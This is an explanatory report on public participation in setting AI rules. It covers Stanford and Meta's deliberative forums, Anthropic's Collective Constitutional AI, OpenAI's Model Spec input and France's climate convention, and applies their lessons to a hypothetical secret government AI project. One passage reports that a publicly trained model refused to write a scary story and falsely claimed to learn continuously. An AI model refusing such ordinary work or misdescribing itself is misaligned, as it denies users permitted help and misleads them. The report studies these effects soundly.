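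The newest forum brought together Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States considered how agents should be used and where users find them most valuable. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to local culture by asking users about their norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people preferred being asked to agents inferring their culture from their location or language, and that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

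Both accounts describe these findings in words, without the item-by-item figures that made it possible to check the 2023 results. They do not show, for example, how much participants' openness to riskier uses changed, or whether that change exceeded any among people who did not deliberate.

Neither account names a product that a company changed because of the forum. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which supports continuing the company's existing work. The companies may well have used the results internally, but outsiders could trace the results' influence only if they knew which findings each company accepted, which it rejected and what it then did. The lab plans another forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

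### Who sets the questions and the briefing

A company that pays for a poll about its own products has an interest in the outcome and can affect it. In 2023, Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. The lab directed the design in collaboration with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. Chang and colleagues say the advisory committee vetted the briefing, but in describing the design they do not say who drafted the briefing or who chose the 38 proposals.

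The choice of proposals probably mattered more than their wording, because a vetting committee can correct a biased paragraph, but participants cannot give a considered judgement on a question they are never asked. The proposals fell under twelve questions, all about how a chatbot should inform, entertain or relate to people. None covered whether a company should release a model at all, or who should pay when a chatbot causes harm.

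The lab's national poll on AI regulation in October 2025 had a more transparent agenda. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on automated decisions. Anyone can read that law and see which provisions the organisers left out, which isn't possible with a list of questions that a company considers important.

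The reviewers of the briefing for the industry-wide forum included the Center for Democracy and Technology, academics from two Indian institutions and the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project had a stake in the event's success, though it may still have reviewed the briefing rigorously. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* notes that the project also advised the group of companies, and the project's own *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes it as having joined them and Stanford in convening the public.

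The sponsor's interest can also show in how people present the results. Chang and colleagues open with four key takeaways. One is that the share of participants who saw AI's impact as positive rose by 4 to 9 percentage points after deliberation, depending on the country. This figure compares participants before and after deliberating, without subtracting any change in the control group. None of the four takeaways mentions the shift against using past conversations without informing the user, which was the largest net shift in two countries. The trade publication MediaPost, in *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*, concluded that people become more receptive to the technology the more they talk about it, and suggested that companies could benefit from teaching consumers through advertising.

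Still, a forum rigged in Meta's favour would be unlikely to have turned Brazilians and Americans against freer use of their data. The lab also published the unfavourable results in full, so readers can correct the emphasis themselves. The arguments for and against each proposal and the panels of competing experts seem to have given participants grounds to disagree with the sponsor.

Hewitt and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether the briefing was eccentric. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models and compared their changes of opinion with those in four Stanford polls, including the American part of the 2023 forum. On the forum's questions, people who discussed the topic with a model tended to move in the same direction as the forum's participants, while people who chatted with a model about travel did not. This suggests that the shifts came from widely available arguments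 rather than from quirks of one briefing. The evidence is not decisive, because AI companies built the models and the questions were about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that experts must choose what goes into a briefing and that no such choice is neutral.

### A poll on a secret project

In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026), a former Meta official who worked on the forums proposes that the public define values and priorities, while experts handle technical implementation and "issues beyond public view (e.g., national security)". A secret project doesn't fit this division, because whether its model should obey an unlawful order is a question of values, but the model itself is beyond public view. If experts decide such questions just because the project is secret, the public loses its say over the systems where officials have the most freedom to act unobserved.

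The lab could recruit people for a poll on a secret project and survey them twice without revealing anything classified, but vetting the briefing would be much harder. In 2023 the advisory committee could compare that year's briefing with public research and with chatbots that anyone could try. On a secret project, reviewers without clearance could still point out loaded language or a missing argument, but they could not check the briefing's claims about what the model can do. Reviewers with clearance could check more, but only what they were allowed to see. Outside experts in the plenary sessions would have the same difficulty.

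The control group would not reveal whether participants had been given accurate information. Suppose officials tell participants that a rival country is six months ahead, and support for shortening safety tests rises by 1.5 points, compared with 0.1 among controls. The calculated effect is 1.4 points whether the claim is true or false. The comparison can therefore show that the event changed people's minds without showing that it informed them.

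Knowledge tests have a similar limit. The 2023 survey included five factual questions, while the Belgian questionnaire had none. The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to present something false as fact) rose by 16 to 21 points in Germany, Spain and the United States, and by 7 in Brazil. But the organisers had put all the answers in the briefing. In a poll on a secret project, participants who repeated an official error from the briefing would be marked correct.

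These problems are smaller when the questions are about values. Participants in 2023 did not need confidential facts about Meta's models to decide whether a chatbot should pretend to be human.

When the right answer depends on hidden facts, organisers could ask conditional questions. Participants might say how much testing they would give up if a rival were a year behind, level or a year ahead. They would then set the rule without relying on officials' estimate of the rival's position, though someone trustworthy would still have to establish which condition held. A British panel on national security data worked with hypothetical scenarios of this kind.

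The organisers could also give the project's unverifiable claims to a randomly chosen half of the small groups. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the managers' control over the facts would matter little for that question. If the conclusions differed, the organisers could publish how much of the support depended on those claims.

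## Public input into model values at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how their models should behave. Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public had written and voted on. OpenAI had people rank sample answers and used the rankings to revise its model specification, the Model Spec. Neither task required confidential information, so both exercises come close to what an assembly on value parameters would do if its members had no security clearances. But company staff selected, reworded and sometimes rejected the public's requests, and staff on a secret project could do the same.

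### Statements and votes at Anthropic

Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its announcement of the results, Anthropic describes the aim as exploring how democratic processes can influence AI development. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the method in detail in a paper also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*. PureSpectrum, a survey company, supplied the participants, 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race.

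The researchers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter they received many junk submissions, and their attempts to educate participants did not solve the problem. They assumed the filter would cause little bias, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about and discussing generative AI, so the filter probably removed many people with little interest in technology. A citizens' assembly instead teaches its members about the subject, which takes days and costs far more.

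Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own for others to vote on. They do not discuss the statements with one another. The researchers required each participant to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They started the list with 21 statements of their own and based seven of these on Anthropic's constitution. Some of the others were deliberately contentious, for example that the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first.

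The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is an average of 38. The two opinion groups they later found also have 1,094 members in total, not 1,002. They do not explain these discrepancies, which are probably too small to affect the result.

Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and off-topic statements, leaving 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with access to email could make such a report. One of the more important choices in a secret project is whether a government's model should report an unlawful order. An official who could remove a proposal as technically impossible would have considerable control over the agenda, and citizens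 without access to the model could not contest that claim.

### How Polis finds agreement across groups

Each person voted on only a small part of the list. The software then placed everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, using principal component analysis, which finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most. A clustering method divided the map into two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. The software used no information about party, race or age to form the groups.

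Polis then gives each statement a group-informed consensus score (Huang and colleagues call it group-aware consensus). The score is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with the statement, multiplied by the same chance for every other group. The estimate for each group is:

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator prevents a few unanimous votes from producing an estimate of 0 or 1. If only two members of a group have voted on a statement and both agree, the estimate is 3/4 rather than 1.

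Suppose one group has 100 voters and the other has 50. A statement that 80 people in the larger group and 40 in the smaller one agree with scores

(81/102) × (41/52) ≈ 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.63

A statement that all 100 people in the larger group but only 20 in the smaller one agree with scores

(101/102) × (21/52) ≈ 0.99 × 0.40 ≈ 0.40

Each statement has support from 120 of the 150 voters, or 80 per cent, so they would tie in a simple count. The Polis score is higher for the one with support in both groups.

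Scores in the Anthropic exercise ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723, so even the first statement in the example would have failed. With two groups, a statement needed about 85 per cent agreement in both, or about 72 per cent in one if the other was unanimous. The researchers chose the cut-off for technical rather than democratic reasons. They had counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the best-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they expected the training method to work best with a text of similar length and density.

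*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants choose would govern. This is only partly true of the vote. Both groups counted equally in the product, so the larger group could not outvote the smaller one, and one vote from the smaller group affected the score almost twice as much as one from the larger group. The objection is stronger for minorities that the software does not identify as a group. If 30 of the 386 people in the smaller group shared a religious objection to a statement, they could lower that group's agreement by at most 8 percentage points, so a statement with high support among other participants would still pass.

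The score also does not settle disagreements. One statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of agreement across the groups, so the public constitution has no rule on the matter. For a secret project, the contested questions may well be the most important ones, such as how far a model should help with surveillance. A method that keeps only the statements nearly everyone accepts would leave these questions to the project's managers.

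Huang and colleagues are encouraged by how little the participants disagreed. They measured division as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so that 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with 85 per cent in favour, 10 per cent against and 5 per cent passing. But people who disagree about what is good can all vote for a vague statement. The final text includes principles that call for the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable", which leaves the model to define these terms.

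### From public statements to principles

The researchers split the winning statements into separate ideas, merged duplicates and reworded the results as instructions for comparing two responses. Two people did the splitting and three did the merging, each independently at first, and they settled differences by consensus. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The new form changed the meaning of prohibitions. Participants had said that AI should never control humans, but this became an instruction to choose the response that is "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", so one is still chosen even if both would do so.

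Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the 75 public principles beside the company's 58. The two texts share roughly half their concepts and values. The public text puts more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often states what the model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's text has principles with no close match in the public text, including cautions about medical advice and a test of whether a response would suit children.

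Neither text covers whose instructions the model should follow when two people give it conflicting orders. The researchers put "The AI should be obedient to the user" on the opening list, but no such principle is among the 75 principles. This was a small gap for a consumer chatbot in 2023, but a secret project would need an answer because its model might receive orders from a minister, a general and the engineers who run it.

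Merging duplicates also affected how much weight each idea carried. Anthropic's constitution includes three differently worded principles about which response is less dangerous for humanity. The public's list had two statements on the same danger, one from the researchers' opening list and one from a participant, which the researchers merged into one principle. If the training process draws every principle equally often, the danger to humanity comes up in about 5 per cent of comparisons under Anthropic's text (3 of 58) and about 1 per cent under the public one (1 of 75). The researchers merged duplicates so that no idea would gain weight just because several people had submitted it. That choice is defensible, but it means that the researchers, not the public, decided how much each idea would count. They concede that they gave all principles the same weight, although some probably matter more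 to people than others.

### How a principle becomes training data

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model largely on AI judgements about harm, whereas earlier methods needed human judgements. A model first answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. Following instructions, it criticises the answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers, then has it produce pairs of answers to further prompts. For each pair, a model estimates which answer better fits one principle from the constitution, and Anthropic uses these estimates as training data.

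Suppose a user asks for the home address of a former partner. One answer lists websites that sell addresses, and the other declines and explains how to contact someone through a lawyer. The principle for this pair is "Choose the response that least invades privacy." If the judging model assigns a 90 per cent probability that the refusal fits the principle better, that probability becomes the pair's label in the training data. Anthropic uses a very large number of such pairs to train a preference model to score answers. Anthropic then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

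The chatbot can answer without looking up a rule because the principles have already shaped it through many small adjustments during training. Each principle influenced those adjustments along with all the others, so it produces a tendency, not a guarantee. A principle also has little effect unless the training prompts raise its subject. Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts for both constitutions and later thought that prompts suited to the public principles might have worked better. A secret project could adopt a principle written by citizens word for word but train on prompts that rarely raise its subject. Citizens who set a binding principle for such a project would therefore need some control over the training prompts and the tests, or at least an independent check on them.

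### What the public's model did differently

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the underlying model, the human feedback on helpfulness and the random seeds. Differences between the two models should therefore come from the constitutions. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also gives Elo scores, a type of rating first used in chess, which the researchers calculated from people's choices between the models' answers.

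| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules did not measurably reduce the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or helpfulness. On harmlessness, the paper's abstract calls the models equivalent, but its results section reports a barely statistically significant gap in favour of Anthropic's constitution. The gap was small, at 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer the Anthropic version in about 53 out of 100 comparisons.

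The public model had lower social bias scores in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark, which tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. The drop was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain this. They also compared the models' opinions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Neither constitution moved the model towards one side. The public model's answers resembled those of every group slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

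Individual answers show how literally the public model could apply a principle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model declined to take a view. But the public model also refused to write a scary story about death, apparently because one of the public's principles was to choose the "least scary" response. When asked if it could learn new things, it claimed that it learned continuously and grew smarter with more data, whereas the other model correctly replied that it did not learn from conversations. A principle about learning from mistakes seems to have outweighed several about truthfulness. The researchers chose prompts that they expected the models to answer differently, so these examples do not show how often such side effects occur.

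The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they had not asked participants which principle should take priority when two conflict. Both omissions would matter more for a secret project, because outsiders could not try the model and notice problems such as a refusal to tell ghost stories.

Anthropic told participants that it would use the rules to instruct its chatbot directly. It did so with a research model, but the rules had much less effect on its product. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The company was free to choose among the rules because it had never promised to adopt them all.

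### OpenAI's grants and early pilots

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The winners included a team from vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for online public consultation, and Chatham House, a British policy institute. Another team tested small-group video calls with an AI facilitator. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions, at least for the time being.

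OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a pilot about AI risks in June 2023. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes how the project used voting software to rank the risks that most concerned the American public. The ranking was meant to inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them. This remit went beyond model values, because release criteria help determine whether a company may put a model on the market. A developer can use such a ranking to choose what to test for, but must still decide which results are bad enough to stop a release.

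In further pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed how models behaved and commented on proposed rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which introduced a major revision that February, reports that the early findings led to some of the changes.

### Ranking answers against the Model Spec

The larger exercise followed in August. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States (*Collective alignment*, 2025). All had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language. They varied in age, education and use of AI, but were not a representative sample of any country or of the world.

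The Anthropic participants had voted on abstract rules without seeing how a model would apply them. OpenAI instead showed people concrete answers and did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each participant received 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where reasonable people disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking and scored a list of criteria for a good answer, to which they could add their own.

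OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training instead of the Model Spec's content. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a different selection could have raised or lowered the figure.

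The researchers then used the disagreements to draft possible new rules in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported the changes. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want an answer to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. But one person cannot read responses from a million people, so OpenAI expects to need automation as the numbers grow.

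Neither method involved going back to the participants. OpenAI did not ask them whether the proposed rules reflected what they had meant, and lists this among the work's limitations. A rule drafted from rankings can easily be too broad, because someone who prefers a frank answer about one conspiracy theory may still want more caution about another.

### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

Internal reviewers decided which proposals to accept. They considered participants' preferences, safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the data could not show. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the outcome on the two most contentious subjects.

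- **Political content:** OpenAI adopted a clarification about political material for a broad audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content because of the risk that people would use it for targeting.
- **Erotica for adults:** OpenAI deferred this change.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about tailored political content. Participants judged each prompt on its own, and a persuasive letter to one kind of voter may seem harmless. Ranking four answers would not reveal the danger of someone producing a different letter for each of a million voters. On erotica, OpenAI notes that participants did not have to weigh children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a model.

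These reasons support waiting, but OpenAI overruled people with arguments it had not put to them, which is a weakness in the design. It could have explained the danger of mass targeting, let them discuss it and asked again. Some might have changed their minds, and others might have suggested a narrower rule. If a secret project's managers rejected a citizens' proposal because of a classified threat, they could not hold such a second round with people who lacked clearance, and the public would have to take their word that the threat justified the rejection.

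### Public input in 2026

OpenAI released the criteria from the 2025 exercise in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid. About 17 people rated the criteria for each prompt. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for example, participants wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials, and did not want the model to imply that poorer people are lazy.

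The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. The shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. The Polis score was meant to reduce this same problem, but here no check across opinion groups protects a minority.

They also tested whether the criteria predict what people want. In a follow-up study, 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The criteria predicted the crowd's average ranking moderately well, matching it on about 75 per cent of comparisons, but missed much of what individuals disagree about.

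Such a dataset could help with compliance, because an inspector could score a secret model's answers against criteria the public had written and publish only the score. Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a research tool and stress that the criteria express the participants' views, not the company's. OpenAI does not require its models to meet the criteria.

OpenAI's staff still make the final decision on its rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that anyone at the company may propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final text. It credits public feedback with many changes since 2024 and promises further investment in collective alignment. OpenAI also released a set of tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Model Spec, so outsiders can see some of the ways a model falls short. A secret project could publish a similar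 document, but outsiders could not repeat the tests.

Public input has had the least effect on whom a model obeys. The Model Spec sets this through a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users and adds hard rules that neither developers nor users can override. OpenAI warned in 2025 that it was less likely to accept public proposals the higher they went in this ranking. The 2025 prompts also took their subjects from twelve parts of the Model Spec that did not include the chain of command. OpenAI may have thought the chain of command too technical for public input or too closely tied to safety, but in a secret project it would determine who controls the model.

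Anthropic has changed the form of its constitution. The version it published in January 2026 is a long prose document that explains the reasons for Claude's values, so a new public exercise could not simply add one-line comparisons to a list. Participants would need to read and discuss passages of argument, which is closer to what a citizens' assembly does than to voting on Polis.

### Deliberation or survey

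The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises had parts of a mini-public's process, but neither had the discussion.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Americans who matched the population on four traits and already followed AI | A diverse group from 19 countries who read English |
| Learning | Instructions and a page of common questions | Sample answers to compare |
| Exchange of views | Votes on other people's statements | None |
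| Reasons | Not required | Written explanation of each ranking |
| Who wrote the rules | Participants, with rewording by researchers | Researchers and AI models |
| Approval of the final text by participants | No | No |

Anthropic's document describes Polis as a platform for online deliberation, although in practice the exercise was a survey in which respondents also wrote many of the questions. This gave them real control over the agenda, more than participants had in Meta's forums, where the organisers supplied the proposals. But a participant who disliked a statement could only vote against it. Nobody had to answer objections, and the only way to suggest a compromise between two statements was to add a third and hope that others would see it. Huang and colleagues themselves propose discussion between participants as an improvement.

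OpenAI's exercise was further from deliberation, because participants never saw each other's views or rated the criteria that others added. It did ask people for their reasons, which most surveys do not, and concrete examples may have helped them notice what they cared about. OpenAI calls for more context and more time for deliberation in future work.

A survey is quick and cheap enough to repeat whenever a company changes its rules, and asking a thousand people can reveal a range of views that a panel of 40 might miss. Surveys are less suited to writing binding principles, because people who must live under a rule need someone to have considered its hard cases and its conflicts with other rules. A secret project could combine surveys with deliberation by collecting statements from thousands of people and having an assembly work through the disagreements.

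The organisers would also need to publish how the public's input was turned into the final rules. Huang and colleagues released anonymous votes, the code for calculating the scores and examples of rejected statements, so anyone can repeat the selection with a different cut-off. OpenAI released the participants' responses. Such records would not disclose a secret project's chips, training methods or capabilities. Without the records, citizens could not tell whether officials had dropped a proposal because too few people supported it or because it was inconvenient.

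## The French climate convention and the question of binding force

Anthropic and OpenAI never promised to adopt the rules that the public proposed. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, came much closer in April 2019, when he announced a citizens' assembly on climate policy, the Citizens' Convention for Climate, and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". Thirty social scientists observed the meetings and surveyed the members, so what came of the promise is unusually well documented. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports their findings. Its co-authors include Landemore, who advocates a global assembly on AI.

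### The promise and the proposals

The convention grew out of the Yellow Vest protests, which began in November 2018 over a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures that protesters considered unfair to the poor. The prime minister asked the members to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". According to CESE, the state advisory council that organised the convention, Macron committed to sending the proposals unfiltered to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or directly into regulations. In return, he wanted texts that the state could enact straight away.

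The organisers generated 300,000 random phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and used quotas for age, gender, education, region, type of settlement and occupation. They did not select for attitudes to climate change, and the members were more concerned about the environment than the French public, although their political leanings matched the public's fairly well. The members met for seven sessions of about three days each between October 2019 and June 2020. The cost rose from a planned 4.5 million euros to 6.7 million.

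Nineteen technical experts advised the members, and six lawyers turned their ideas into draft legislation, which Giraudet and colleagues believe no earlier assembly had attempted. A governance committee steered the debate by choosing the five themes, but the members could still refuse a subject, and they took the carbon tax off the agenda. They had less evidence about what their measures would achieve. The experts rated how far each measure would cut emissions, on a scale from low to high, but shared these estimates only days before the final vote, and nobody had worked out whether the measures together would cut emissions by 40 per cent.

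In June 2020 the members voted on 44 blocks of measures and approved 43 of them, containing 149 proposals. They rejected a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours. A lower speed limit on motorways passed with 60 per cent, and every other approved block had at least 85 per cent. The final report won 95 per cent of the votes cast (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2021). The members wanted referendums on two changes to the constitution and on a crime of "ecocide", meaning severe damage to the environment, but voted against a referendum on their technical measures.

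### What became of the 149 proposals

A week later Macron accepted 146 proposals and rejected three. He argued that a new preamble to the constitution would place nature above civil liberties and that a 4 per cent tax on dividends would make France less competitive. He also rejected a lower motorway speed limit, because a lower limit on rural roads had helped to set off the Yellow Vest protests and he did not want to repeat the mistake.

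The government then wrote its own climate bill instead of submitting the members' texts. According to Natura Sciences (2021), about 40 of the measures were in the bill, and the government dealt with others through the budget, a recovery plan and decrees. In its impact study, the government estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target, but the High Council on Climate, an expert body, suspected the true figure was lower. Members of the National Assembly proposed more than 7,000 amendments before parliament agreed on a law in July 2021.

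Many proposals survived in a weaker form. The government made ecocide a lesser offence rather than a crime. The members had also asked for a ban on advertising that people have not chosen to see. A follow-up table from the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) lists this proposal as "partially implemented". The law gave consumers, municipalities and the media more control over their exposure to advertising, but did not include the ban, in order to protect property rights and the freedom to do business.

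Macron had agreed to only one referendum, and it never took place. It would have amended Article 1 of the constitution to say that the Republic "guarantees" the preservation of the environment and the fight against climate change. Both houses of parliament first had to adopt the same wording. Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention* (2021) explains that senators objected that "guarantees" would oblige the state to succeed, not merely to try. The prime minister abandoned the bill in July 2021.

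Estimates of how much of the package France carried out differ. In February 2021 the government said that 75 of the 146 measures Macron had accepted were in force and the other 71 were on the way. With four more years of evidence, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* that the state had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations as proposed and another 51 per cent in modified form. They consider this a larger impact than people generally assume, partly because some of the proposals had not been in political debate before. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed recommendations.

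The official tally did not separate measures adopted as written from those the government had changed. Independent researchers could make that distinction because the proposals, the bill and the decrees were all public.

### The members' marks

The members met again online in February 2021 to judge the government's response. The technical and legal advisers first told them how closely the government had followed each measure. The members then gave marks from 0 to 10.

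| Question | Average mark |
|---|---|
| The government's follow-up on the proposals | 3.3 |
| Whether that follow-up made it possible to reach the 40 per cent target fairly | 2.5 |
| The convention's contribution to the fight against climate change | 6.0 |
| Whether citizens' assemblies can improve democratic life | 7.6 |

Giraudet and colleagues noticed that about 20 ballots gave a zero on question after question, however well the government had done, and suspect a protest vote. The first question received 96 valid marks. Without 20 zeros, the average would have risen to about 4.2, which is still poor. The highest mark for any measure was 6.1, for the change to Article 1, which failed five months later.

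### Were the recommendations binding?

The French climate convention's recommendations were not binding. No French law gave the convention any power of decision, and the prime minister's letter committed the government only to respond publicly. The president could not have bound parliament, because the French constitution reserves the power to vote laws to parliament. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a manifesto for democratic control of AI, cites the convention in support of assemblies with real authority over AI companies, but wrongly claims that it "produced binding climate recommendations".

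Macron's "no filter" promise sounded binding, and people understandably took it that way. Carnegie Endowment (2020), in a comparison with Britain's climate assembly, interpreted it as an expectation that the convention's policies would be enacted by one route or another. Macron later told critics that he did not have to treat the text as "the Bible or the Koran" just because 150 citizens had written it. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the episode a cautionary tale of a state "making a promise it cannot keep".

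Even if Macron could not have kept a promise to enact everything, he could have kept a narrower one to have the government put the members' texts before parliament unchanged and let parliament reject or amend them. He and the government broke that promise when he vetoed three proposals and ministers rewrote many others, and nobody could take them to court for it. In May 2021, Paula Forteza, a member of the National Assembly, asked the environment minister on a citizen's behalf about the "without filter" promise and the climate bill. The official record of her question, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (Forteza, 2021), shows that it lapsed when her term ended 13 months later.

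Other advocates of assemblies on AI describe the precedents more carefully. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) credits Ireland's assemblies with leading to successful referendums and mentions the French convention without calling it binding.

### Consultations on AI with no promise at all

Governments that ask the public about AI usually promise much less than Macron did. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares open calls for comment in the United States, Colombia and Australia. The calls were open to anyone, so they were not mini-publics, and few people responded.

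| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models with openly available weights | National AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time open | Five weeks, 2024 | Nine days, 2024 | Nine weeks, 2023 |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |

The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. In its final report, the agency noted that it had sought comments but did not show what difference they had made. Colombia's ministry published its final roadmap six days after the call closed and claimed that the comments had improved it, but the structure and content were the same as in the draft. More than half of the Colombian respondents were academics.

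Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems harsh on Australia. By their own account, its government published a response that linked concerns to planned measures, and set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards after submissions had asked for specialist oversight. Their conclusion is better supported for the other two governments.

These results suggest that officials who merely ask for comments can easily ignore them. With 510 separate submissions, an official can nearly always find one that supports the existing plan. The results do not show that a mini-public would have done better, but its members agree on a single text, which makes it easier to see what a government leaves out. Moseley and Herman (2026), in *Assessing the potential of citizens’ deliberative forums to revitalise political engagement*, still count cherry-picking among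 the main weaknesses of mini-publics, and blame it partly on their advisory status.

### Arrangements with more force

In Ireland, the binding force came from voters, because the constitution can change only if parliament passes an amendment and the people approve it in a referendum. A citizens' assembly can recommend an amendment, but the government does not have to put it forward. Giraudet and colleagues count three referendums that followed Irish assemblies. Voters followed the recommendations to repeal the abortion ban and, in 2015, to allow same-sex marriage, but they refused to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. A third of the members of the body that considered marriage and the presidential age were politicians, so it was not a pure mini-public, but their presence may have helped its proposals in parliament.

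The Canadian province of British Columbia made a firmer commitment in advance, promising a referendum on whatever voting system a citizens' assembly proposed. The assembly could therefore put its own text to voters without the government's approval, but could not enact it. In 2005 almost 58 per cent of voters supported the proposal, just short of the 60 per cent the government had required.

Under rules adopted for citizens' panels in the Polish city of Gdańsk, which began in 2016, the mayor committed to carrying out any recommendation that at least 80 per cent of the members supported. He could use his own judgement on the rest. This is the closest of these arrangements to direct decision-making by a mini-public. But it depended on the mayor's word, because Polish law does not give a panel drawn by lot the power to give orders to a city government. It also covered only matters within the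 mayor's powers.

Gdańsk's 80 per cent threshold would have excluded only one of the 43 blocks that the French members approved, the one on the speed limit. Members who have worked together for months tend to support one another's proposals, particularly when they vote on packages. An assembly that copied the Gdańsk rule would need to vote on each proposal separately, or the threshold would filter out few weak ones.

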